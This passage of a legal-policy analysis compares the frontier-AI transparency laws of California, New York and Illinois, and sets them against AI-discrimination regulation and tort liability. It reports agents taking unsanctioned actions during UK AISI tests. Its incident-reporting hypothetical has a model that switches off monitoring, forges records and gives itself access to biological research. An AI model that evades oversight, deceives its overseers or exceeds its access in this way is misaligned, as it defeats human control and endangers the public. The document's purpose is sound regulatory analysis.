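Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers in New York if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. A hospital chain that runs its hiring software on a frontier model, for example, has no obligations under the act. The answer is less clear for a firm that downloads another company's frontier model and trains it further. The California and New York definitions count the computing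 that the firm itself has used or intends to use, so they probably don't cover a firm that retrains a powerful model with little computing.

The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Because the test includes affiliates, a small laboratory controlled by a large technology company can count as a large developer. But the test measures revenue rather than spending, so a new laboratory with five billion dollars from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework.

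### The published framework

Large developers must post a "frontier AI framework" on their websites. Companies were already writing such documents voluntarily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A developer commits in advance to taking particular safety measures if its model crosses a particular threshold of dangerous capability. The California Legislature found that the major developers had adopted this practice but that not all of them reported sufficiently or consistently.

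Under the acts, the framework must describe how the developer:

- builds national, international and industry standards into the framework
- sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards in response to the results
- reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
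- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report
- protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts, and that determine how the model responds) from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its staff carry out these processes
- manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

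The list sets no minimum standard for any topic. No act specifies which capabilities are too dangerous to release or how good a safeguard has to be. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific on at least one point. Zhang and colleagues note that, under the code, developers should define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. New York comes a little closer to that specificity than the other states because its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

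A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. It may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

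### The report at each release

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page even if the law didn't require it.

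Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put this in a system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

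A model that a company uses only internally triggers no release report, because the acts define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Because a developer may use its most capable model only internally, to write code or do research, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

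### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in all three acts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that something the developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to property losses of more than one billion dollars. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing at least one of these things:

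- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The acts exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, even if the loss is far more than a billion dollars.

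The scope is narrow in large part because the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals use a model to plan ten unconnected poisonings that kill twenty people each, two hundred people die, but the poisonings don't qualify because no single incident kills more than fifty. A single autonomous cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion worth of equipment does qualify, even if nobody is hurt.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

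A developer has to report an incident only if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

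Only the deception clause applies before any harm has occurred, which makes the clause on weights weak. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model, these acts would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, although the state would benefit most from a warning before then.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act by Gomez and others, who found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

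Recent events show how much these gaps can leave unreported. Schwab and colleagues write that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Unless someone was injured, such an event is reportable only under the deception clause. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into someone else's server may not have deceived its developer, so the acts as worded would probably allow the developer not to report it.

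### Deadlines, whistleblowers and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, it starts when the developer learns such facts "or" determines that an incident has occurred. A developer might argue that it can wait for the later of the two, but relying on that would be unwise. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of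 critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

All three acts exempt the reports from public records law, and the public gets only anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly state report. These yearly reports begin in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois.

The state mostly learns what developers choose to tell it, so employees are an important second source. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the protection does not mention journalists. It covers only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in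 another department who discovers a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. In California, once an employee shows that unlawful retaliation was a contributing factor in, say, her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court may order the developer to pay her legal fees. Illinois left out both of these rules, and the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

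The state attorney general enforces each of the three acts and can seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. New York and Illinois expressly deny individuals the right to sue for violations. Both also require large developers to register, disclose their major owners and pay a share of the state's costs, and they set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

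| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Revenue above 500 million dollars | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
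| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million for the first violation, 3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The start date for release reports in Illinois is less clear than it looks in the table. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the transparency reporting and audit requirements at January 2028. The statute sets that date for the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for the release report. A cautious developer would start in 2027, which would take little extra work if it already publishes system cards to comply with California's law.

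### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Most provisions of these transparency laws concern documents, but the laws also regulate conduct. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework, so a company that fully discloses its safety procedures but then ignores them has broken the law.

Suppose a developer's framework states that it will not release a model capable of expert-level help with biological weapons until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. The developer then releases such a model before the testers finish. Without the statute, it would have broken a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, the attorney general can quote the commitment from the company's website, show when the testing finished, and ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million. The state does not have to prove that the model was dangerous, that anyone was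 harmed, or that outside testing is a good idea.

Letting each developer write the safety framework it must follow spares the legislature from writing technical standards that it may not understand and that would soon go out of date. The drawback is that developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since firm commitments expose them to penalties that a vaguer competitor avoids. If a framework says only that the company "considers external testing where appropriate", the attorney general has very little to enforce. New York's requirement of detail discourages such vagueness, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

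The developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It appears to have thirty days from the change to publish the revised version, so a company could drop its commitment to outside testing on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and tell the public on 31 March. It is debatable whether the company would have violated "its own" framework in the meantime. It would still have to publish a justification for the change, and customers, journalists and legislators could compare the old version with the new one.

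Besides requiring disclosure, the acts also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents that the acts require, so a statement in an executive's interview could violate it. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but an honest statement may still violate the ban if the executive did not check the facts.

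The Illinois audit addresses a practical problem with both duties, since an attorney general can seldom see what happens inside the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

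The auditor then reports any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days of receiving it. An unfavourable audit would give the attorney general a good starting point for an investigation, though it is not itself a violation.

The audit measures a company against its own framework, however, and a developer that promised little can pass easily. Nor does the state get the full report. The developer sends it the redacted version, and if officials ask for access, the redactions still apply. (The act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have thought that officials might obtain one somehow.)

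### Two developers under the three acts

If a developer with $200 million in revenue has trained a model above the compute threshold and sells access to it in all three states, it must publish the basic release report, report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as other covered developers, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it must also notify covered employees of their rights and leave them free to report dangers. It does not have to write a framework, publish risk assessments, register or hire an auditor.

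The civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident as required would face no penalty under any of the three acts. An employee in California could still sue over retaliation, and an attorney general might try a general consumer protection law, since the acts leave other legal remedies in place.

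A developer with $2 billion in revenue has all of these duties and the heavier ones. It must keep a framework on its website that is detailed enough to meet New York's requirements, and add summaries of its risk assessments to each system card. It must also send internal-use summaries to three state offices, register in New York and Illinois, and run the anonymous channel that California and Illinois require. From 2028, it also needs an auditor.

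Suppose this larger developer uses one of its models to maintain its own computer systems. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find logs showing that the model, during ordinary work rather than a test, switched off a monitoring tool and forged records to hide it. While unmonitored, the model gave itself access to the company's most dangerous biological research. Nobody has been hurt, but the company reasonably believes this was the kind of deception the fourth clause describes.

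The company must report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to two recipients in Illinois, the attorney general and the combined Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It has until 16 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, which this one did. If the engineers had found that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have had to alert a suitable authority by Tuesday morning.

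If the company reported the incident to no one, and these were its first violations, the maximum penalty would be one million dollars in each of the three states, assuming each treated the failure as a single violation. The three-million-dollar total is about thirteen hours of the company's revenue. The penalty alone would do little to deter it, but the publicity from three lawsuits over a concealed incident might.

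### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics object that a fixed compute threshold will miss dangerous models, because compute is only a proxy for capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to produce in 2026, and better methods halve that requirement every year. By 2028 it takes only 10^26 operations, which does not exceed the threshold. New developers can then build a model with the same capability without publishing anything or reporting any incident. A firm that retrains another company's frontier model with little compute may be able to do so sooner.

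Schwab and colleagues place two well-known developers, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, below the training-compute threshold based on published estimates, although both release general-purpose models. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

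Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that developers at least know in advance whether a threshold covers them. A law that covered only dangerous models would need another rule to decide who must test for danger. This reply is strong as it applies to developers, but outsiders have a harder time telling who is covered. Schwab and colleagues had to use third-party estimates, and SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to look for definitions that outsiders can verify.

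The threshold also spares small firms. A run of 10^26 operations on the cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier takes about 2,800 hours. At two dollars per chip per hour, renting the cluster would cost roughly 140 million dollars, which very few start-ups could pay. New York's original act also protected small firms with a separate cost test, covering a model only if the computing to train it cost more than 100 million dollars, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment dropped that test to match California. Because the heaviest duties also depend on a firm's revenue, it is hard to argue that these laws burden a garage inventor. But the protection depends on prices, and cheaper chips would bring smaller firms over the threshold even if their models were no more dangerous.

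The usual answer to both problems is that the state can update the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the legislature would have to pass another bill to change them. The department is also instructed to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at the frontier of AI development. If leading developers start to use ten times as much compute, the department would have reason to recommend a higher threshold, which would release older models from the law even if they remained as dangerous as before. The critics instead want a threshold that falls as smaller models become more capable.

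The review is therefore a poor answer to the objection, although it may keep the law's burden on the richest companies. A better answer would be to stop using the same compute threshold for every duty. Frameworks and audits are expensive, so there is a good case for requiring them only from companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. An incident report, however, is a few paragraphs long. California and Illinois already encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. Either state could make those reports compulsory, and a small company would not have to do anything until it had a critical incident to report.

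## How discrimination and catastrophic harm differ as objects of regulation

Colorado's 2024 act would have made thousands of businesses guard against discrimination, while the frontier acts make a handful of developers publish how they guard against catastrophe. A defender of this arrangement can say that it follows from the harms themselves. The argument has seven premises:

1. Any business that uses software to choose among people can discriminate, but only a few companies can build a model capable of mass harm.
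2. Discrimination happens often and typically costs each victim a job, a loan or a flat. A catastrophe may never happen, but it could kill thousands.
3. One event is enough to reveal a catastrophe, whereas discrimination by software often shows up only in statistics.
4. Applicants, employers and software vendors each hold part of the evidence of discrimination. Developers hold nearly all the evidence of catastrophic risk.
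5. A court can compensate a rejected applicant. It cannot compensate the dead, and the company responsible may be unable to pay their families.
6. Civil rights law already forbids discrimination, but no older law deals specifically with dangerous models.
7. A compute threshold picks out the developers who could cause a catastrophe, and no such number picks out biased employers.

The defender concludes that legislatures should leave discrimination mostly to civil rights law and the courts, and should make frontier developers disclose their risks before harm occurs.

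### Existing law, and harms that show up only in numbers

When Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill in March 2025, he noted that laws on discriminatory practices, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But existing law covers careless AI developers too. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In one of the paper's examples, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes a badly secured test environment and damages machines worldwide. That company may well be liable under current law. So if existing law were enough to make Virginia's bill redundant, the frontier acts would be redundant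 too.

The contrast between single events and statistics is correct but incomplete. In the earlier hiring example, the hospital chain selected 90 of 200 applicants from group A and 55 of 200 from group B. Picking 145 people at random would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tries. Now suppose a small clinic uses the same scorer on 20 applicants from each group and selects nine from A and six from B. The ratio between the groups, 0.67, is nearly as bad, but random picking would produce a gap of at least three people about half the time. Neither the clinic nor a visiting inspector can tell from the clinic's records whether the scorer is biased.

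People can recognize a catastrophe without statistics once it has happened, but estimating the risk beforehand is harder. Frontier developers are worse off than the clinic here because they have hardly any events to count. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in four every year, ten years would still pass without one about one time in eighteen, so a clean record proves little. Developers have to rely instead on capability tests and near misses, few of which outsiders see.

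### Shavell's four conditions

So the useful comparison is between how well lawsuits alone would control each harm. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability, which makes an injurer pay after the harm, with regulation, which sets rules beforehand. He identified four conditions that favour one or the other:

- whether the state or the private parties know more about the risk
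- whether the injurer could pay for the harm
- how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

In the basic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes minimizes the same total, so it chooses that level of care without an official telling it to. If the company does not understand its own risks, cannot pay for the harm, or expects not to be sued, the total it minimizes no longer matches society's.

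### The conditions applied to a biased hiring tool

Most employers can afford to pay a rejected applicant's lost wages, so ability to pay is seldom an obstacle to liability in hiring cases. Differences in knowledge also favour liability to some extent, because a hospital knows more than a state agency about what nursing requires and is better placed to choose a tool for scoring applicants. But Shavell points out that liability also depends on victims recognising how the harm came about, and a rejected nurse usually sees only a rejection email.

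The big weakness of relying on lawsuits is that an employer may escape them. The alternative scorer described earlier, which ignored gaps in employment, would have found eight more qualified nurses from group B. Suppose each of the eight lost $20,000 in wages before finding other work, or $160,000 in all. If switching scorers would cost the hospital $50,000, the switch is worth making. But if each nurse has only a 5 percent chance of finding out what happened and winning compensation, the hospital expects to pay $8,000, so it saves money by keeping the old scorer.

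Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay them, which here means awarding each successful nurse $400,000. A legislature could instead improve the nurses' chances of suing successfully through notices to applicants, records of who applied, and comparisons of selection rates. If one in three could sue successfully, the hospital would expect to pay about $53,000 and would switch.

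Administrative costs are high under either system. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and a nurse whose lawyer would cost more than $20,000 will probably not sue unless she can join others. But liability costs arise only when somebody claims to have been harmed. If 10,000 employers each spent $5,000 on an annual assessment, they would spend $50 million a year whether or not their tools were biased.

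For hiring tools, then, the four conditions favour civil rights suits and legal duties that make those suits easier to bring. They give little support to requiring a yearly assessment from every employer, and they do not always favour disclosure. Where the harm is visible only in aggregate, a notice to each applicant will not reveal it, so the law has to impose a conduct duty by requiring someone to compare outcomes across groups of applicants.

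### The conditions applied to a mass-casualty event

If a terrorist group uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, and the developer could have prevented it, the damages may far exceed what the developer can pay. This can seriously weaken the developer's financial incentive to prevent such harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It saves society an expected $100 million a year. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it an expected $20 million a year, less than the safeguard costs.

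How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the event. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the limit of commercial insurance. Based on their finances in mid-2025, which go out of date quickly, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to supply more money. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, damages would reach $20 billion at 2,000 deaths. Just over fifty deaths, the threshold in the frontier acts, would cost about $500 million, which a rich company could survive. The insolvency argument is therefore strong for a pandemic but fairly weak for the smallest events that the acts call catastrophic.

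Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, came to doubt that insolvency was the main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. If he is right, the threat of damages is a weak deterrent even for companies that could pay them.

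A developer might also escape liability. The families would have to connect the attack to the model and the model to something the developer failed to do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have warned publicly about misuse, so it would be harder for them to argue that they couldn't foresee it, but some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse.

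*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the best case for relying on liability even though no court can collect damages for an event that bankrupts the developer. Weil would have courts collect in advance, through punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives another $20 million. Insurance requirements would make developers pay something as soon as they deployed a risky system.

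This would repair the incentive if it worked. But the punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil concedes that courts resist high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness. He also concedes that the scheme fails if no near miss precedes the catastrophe. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, when they are the only people with the knowledge to do it. If near misses led to larger awards, developers would presumably be even less willing to look for them. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

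Other proposals directly address the risk that a company cannot pay for the damage it causes. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay, which would give each a stake in its rivals' safety. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), drew on nuclear power law to propose liability without proof of fault, with a cap to keep the risk insurable. Weil rejects a cap, arguing that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but do not know how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

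*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that lawsuits may be cheaper to administer than regulation when dealing with very improbable events. That advantage matters less when the state has only a handful of companies to supervise.

Most of this favours regulation, but not disclosure in particular. Shavell concluded in 1984 that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways". A duty to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote itself is a weak direct constraint. Required tests or minimum security for model weights would constrain developers more directly. Ramakrishnan wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce their risks, with independent parties empowered to check. Illinois's audits partly meet that proposal.

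If Weil is right that no regulator can yet write rules that would ensure safety, a state has good reason to start by collecting information through disclosure, and a reporting duty counteracts the temptation not to look. But this argument supports disclosure only as a first stage, and it doesn't require a choice between regulation and liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying.

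### Who reads the disclosures

US credit law has required notices to individuals for about fifty years. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant within thirty days and either give the specific principal reasons or say that she can ask for them. The act's regulation bars the lender from saying only that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

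Suppose a lender refuses a nurse a car loan because her credit file includes a default by someone with the same name. The lender's notice mentions a default, so she orders her credit report, finds the mistake, has the agency correct it and applies again. The system works because the error is visible in one person's file and that person has a strong reason to look for it.

The notice is much less useful against disparate impact, because the nurse cannot learn from it whether the lender refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. For home loans, a separate federal law requires larger lenders to report applicants' race, sex and income along with the outcome, and the government publishes much of the data. Regulators and researchers can then make the comparison that no applicant could make alone. Discrimination law therefore needs disclosure both to applicants and to regulators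 and researchers.

Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, follows the credit model fairly closely. National Law Review describes the law's rights to disclosure, correction and human review. The state attorney general proposed detailed rules for these rights in August 2026. The law also sets out how courts may divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under state law. So a notice can lead to a lawsuit, although SB 26-189 gives individuals no right to sue over a missing notice.

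Unlike the rejected nurse, the people a catastrophe might kill do not know that they will be affected, and they could do little with a frontier developer's safety framework if they did. The framework is useful to regulators who compare developers' promises, researchers who can judge whether a test measures what the developer claims, and investors who want to know what liabilities they might be taking on. These readers need technical detail that would only confuse someone contesting a loan refusal.

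Victims might later use the framework in a lawsuit, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when frontier companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues also say that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. One developer's published precautions could then help show that a less careful competitor was negligent.

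### One vendor, many employers

Mobley v. Workday challenges the premise that discrimination has many separate sources. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used it, and every one rejected him. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he began to suspect software when a rejection arrived at 1:30 AM on a weekend. A notice would have told him that employers were using software to screen applicants.

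Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, which left mainly disparate impact claims. A law limited to intentional discrimination, like Texas's, would not have helped him.

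On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act may proceed, while a claim about Asian American applicants was dismissed on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that the software penalises gaps in employment, which can disadvantage people who have been ill. They also allege that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Lin found this allegation sufficient at this stage to apply California law even to applicants and jobs elsewhere, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The order did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and says its customers control their own hiring.

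If the plaintiffs are right, one design decision can affect applicants to thousands of employers, and a state could address much of the harm by regulating a few vendors. Bias would also be easier to detect. The clinic with 40 applicants cannot distinguish bias from chance, but a vendor that scores applicants for a thousand such clinics could do so quickly if it had data on their demographic groups. The law could even set a threshold based on, for example, the number of people a tool scores each year.

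Workday's defence is still partly persuasive as an argument about regulation, because employers decide which jobs to advertise, which requirements to set and how to use a score. A law aimed only at vendors would miss those decisions. The case also shows that existing law can be slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties were still arguing over which claims could go forward.

### A catastrophe that starts with the deployer

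The opposite hard case is a catastrophe that depends on how a customer uses a model. For example, a small contract laboratory might connect a frontier model to its DNA synthesis machines and take orders through a chat window. If the laboratory stopped checking who its own customers were in order to win business, one of them could obtain material for a biological weapon.

*Catastrophic Liability* relies on the idea, which it also finds in the EU's AI Act, that a frontier model's capabilities can pose threats regardless of intended use. This is a good reason to regulate developers, but it doesn't justify regulating only them. Without the laboratory's machines, the customer would have had only text. Yet the frontier acts impose no duties on the laboratory, because it didn't train a model. The laboratory probably also has too little money for the threat of damages to deter it.

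Shavell's conditions suggest a rule requiring the laboratory to take precautions such as checking customers and screening orders. The rule could cover anyone with the relevant equipment, whatever software they use. The developer can also look for suspicious use and cut off access if the laboratory reaches the model through the developer's servers. It cannot do so if the laboratory runs its own copy from weights the developer has released, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose strict liability for dangerous objects that have left the maker's control.

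### Differences in the harms and differences in the politics

Some of the differences come from the harms themselves and would exist under any legislature. A pandemic can do more damage than any company could pay for, unlike a lost job. Bias produces outcomes that someone can count, but an unprecedented disaster has no past cases from which to estimate its risk.

Other differences come from drafting and policy choices. Colorado's law covered thousands of businesses because legislators put duties on nearly every deployer, although they could have started with the largest vendors. The scope of existing civil rights law also depends on who is in power. In 2026, for example, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the federal disparate-impact guidelines, but this did not make any hiring tool less biased.

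The frontier acts' revenue threshold is hard to justify by the harms they address. By Shavell's reasoning, companies with few assets need regulation most, because the threat of damages deters them least. Yet the acts impose the lightest requirements on the developers with the least revenue. Legislators may sensibly want to spare small firms the expense, but that is a judgment about who should bear costs and does not mean that small firms' models are safer.

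The difference in harms does not fully explain the depth of the duties either. If it did, the strictest duties would fall on the few companies that could cause a catastrophe. But Colorado's 2024 act would have imposed a duty of care on even the smallest deployers, while the frontier acts impose none. Uncertainty about which safeguards work is a decent reason to begin with disclosure, but it does not explain why the penalty for concealing a critical safety incident is so low. The companies' lobbying probably explains more.

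## Why broad discrimination bills stalled

Legislators in Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and California tried to make businesses in many sectors guard against biased software. Only Colorado's bill became law, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Companies lobbied against both these broad discrimination bills and the frontier acts, so lobbying alone cannot explain why only the frontier acts survived.

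Explanations for why broad discrimination bills stalled include the number of businesses that would have to pay, overlap with civil rights law, vague terms, the cost to small firms, party politics, and governors' fear of losing investment. These explanations often appear in the same letter or speech. But they predict different outcomes in different states, so comparing the cases can separate some of them.

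### Colorado enacts a law and takes it back

Colorado Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but set out his reservations in a letter to legislators (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He warned of a "complex compliance regime" that could stifle innovation (The Sum & Substance, *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). He wanted industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024).

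Polis asked for changes to the bill as he signed it, which gave its opponents good reason to keep lobbying. A week later, trade associations representing thousands of companies told him in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), that the legislature had not addressed most of their concerns.

Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, and the legislature adopted its framework largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). (By then the AI company xAI had sued to block the 2024 act, and the attorney general had agreed to hold off enforcing it.)

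After two years of deadlock, the replacement bill, SB 26-189, became law in two weeks. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that its sponsors introduced it on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House passed it on 9 May. The House vote was 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the first "was pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps ahead of his time.

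### What the new Colorado law drops, keeps and widens

SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements that companies run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and report any discrimination they discover to the attorney general. It still requires developers to give information to deployers, and deployers to inform the people affected.

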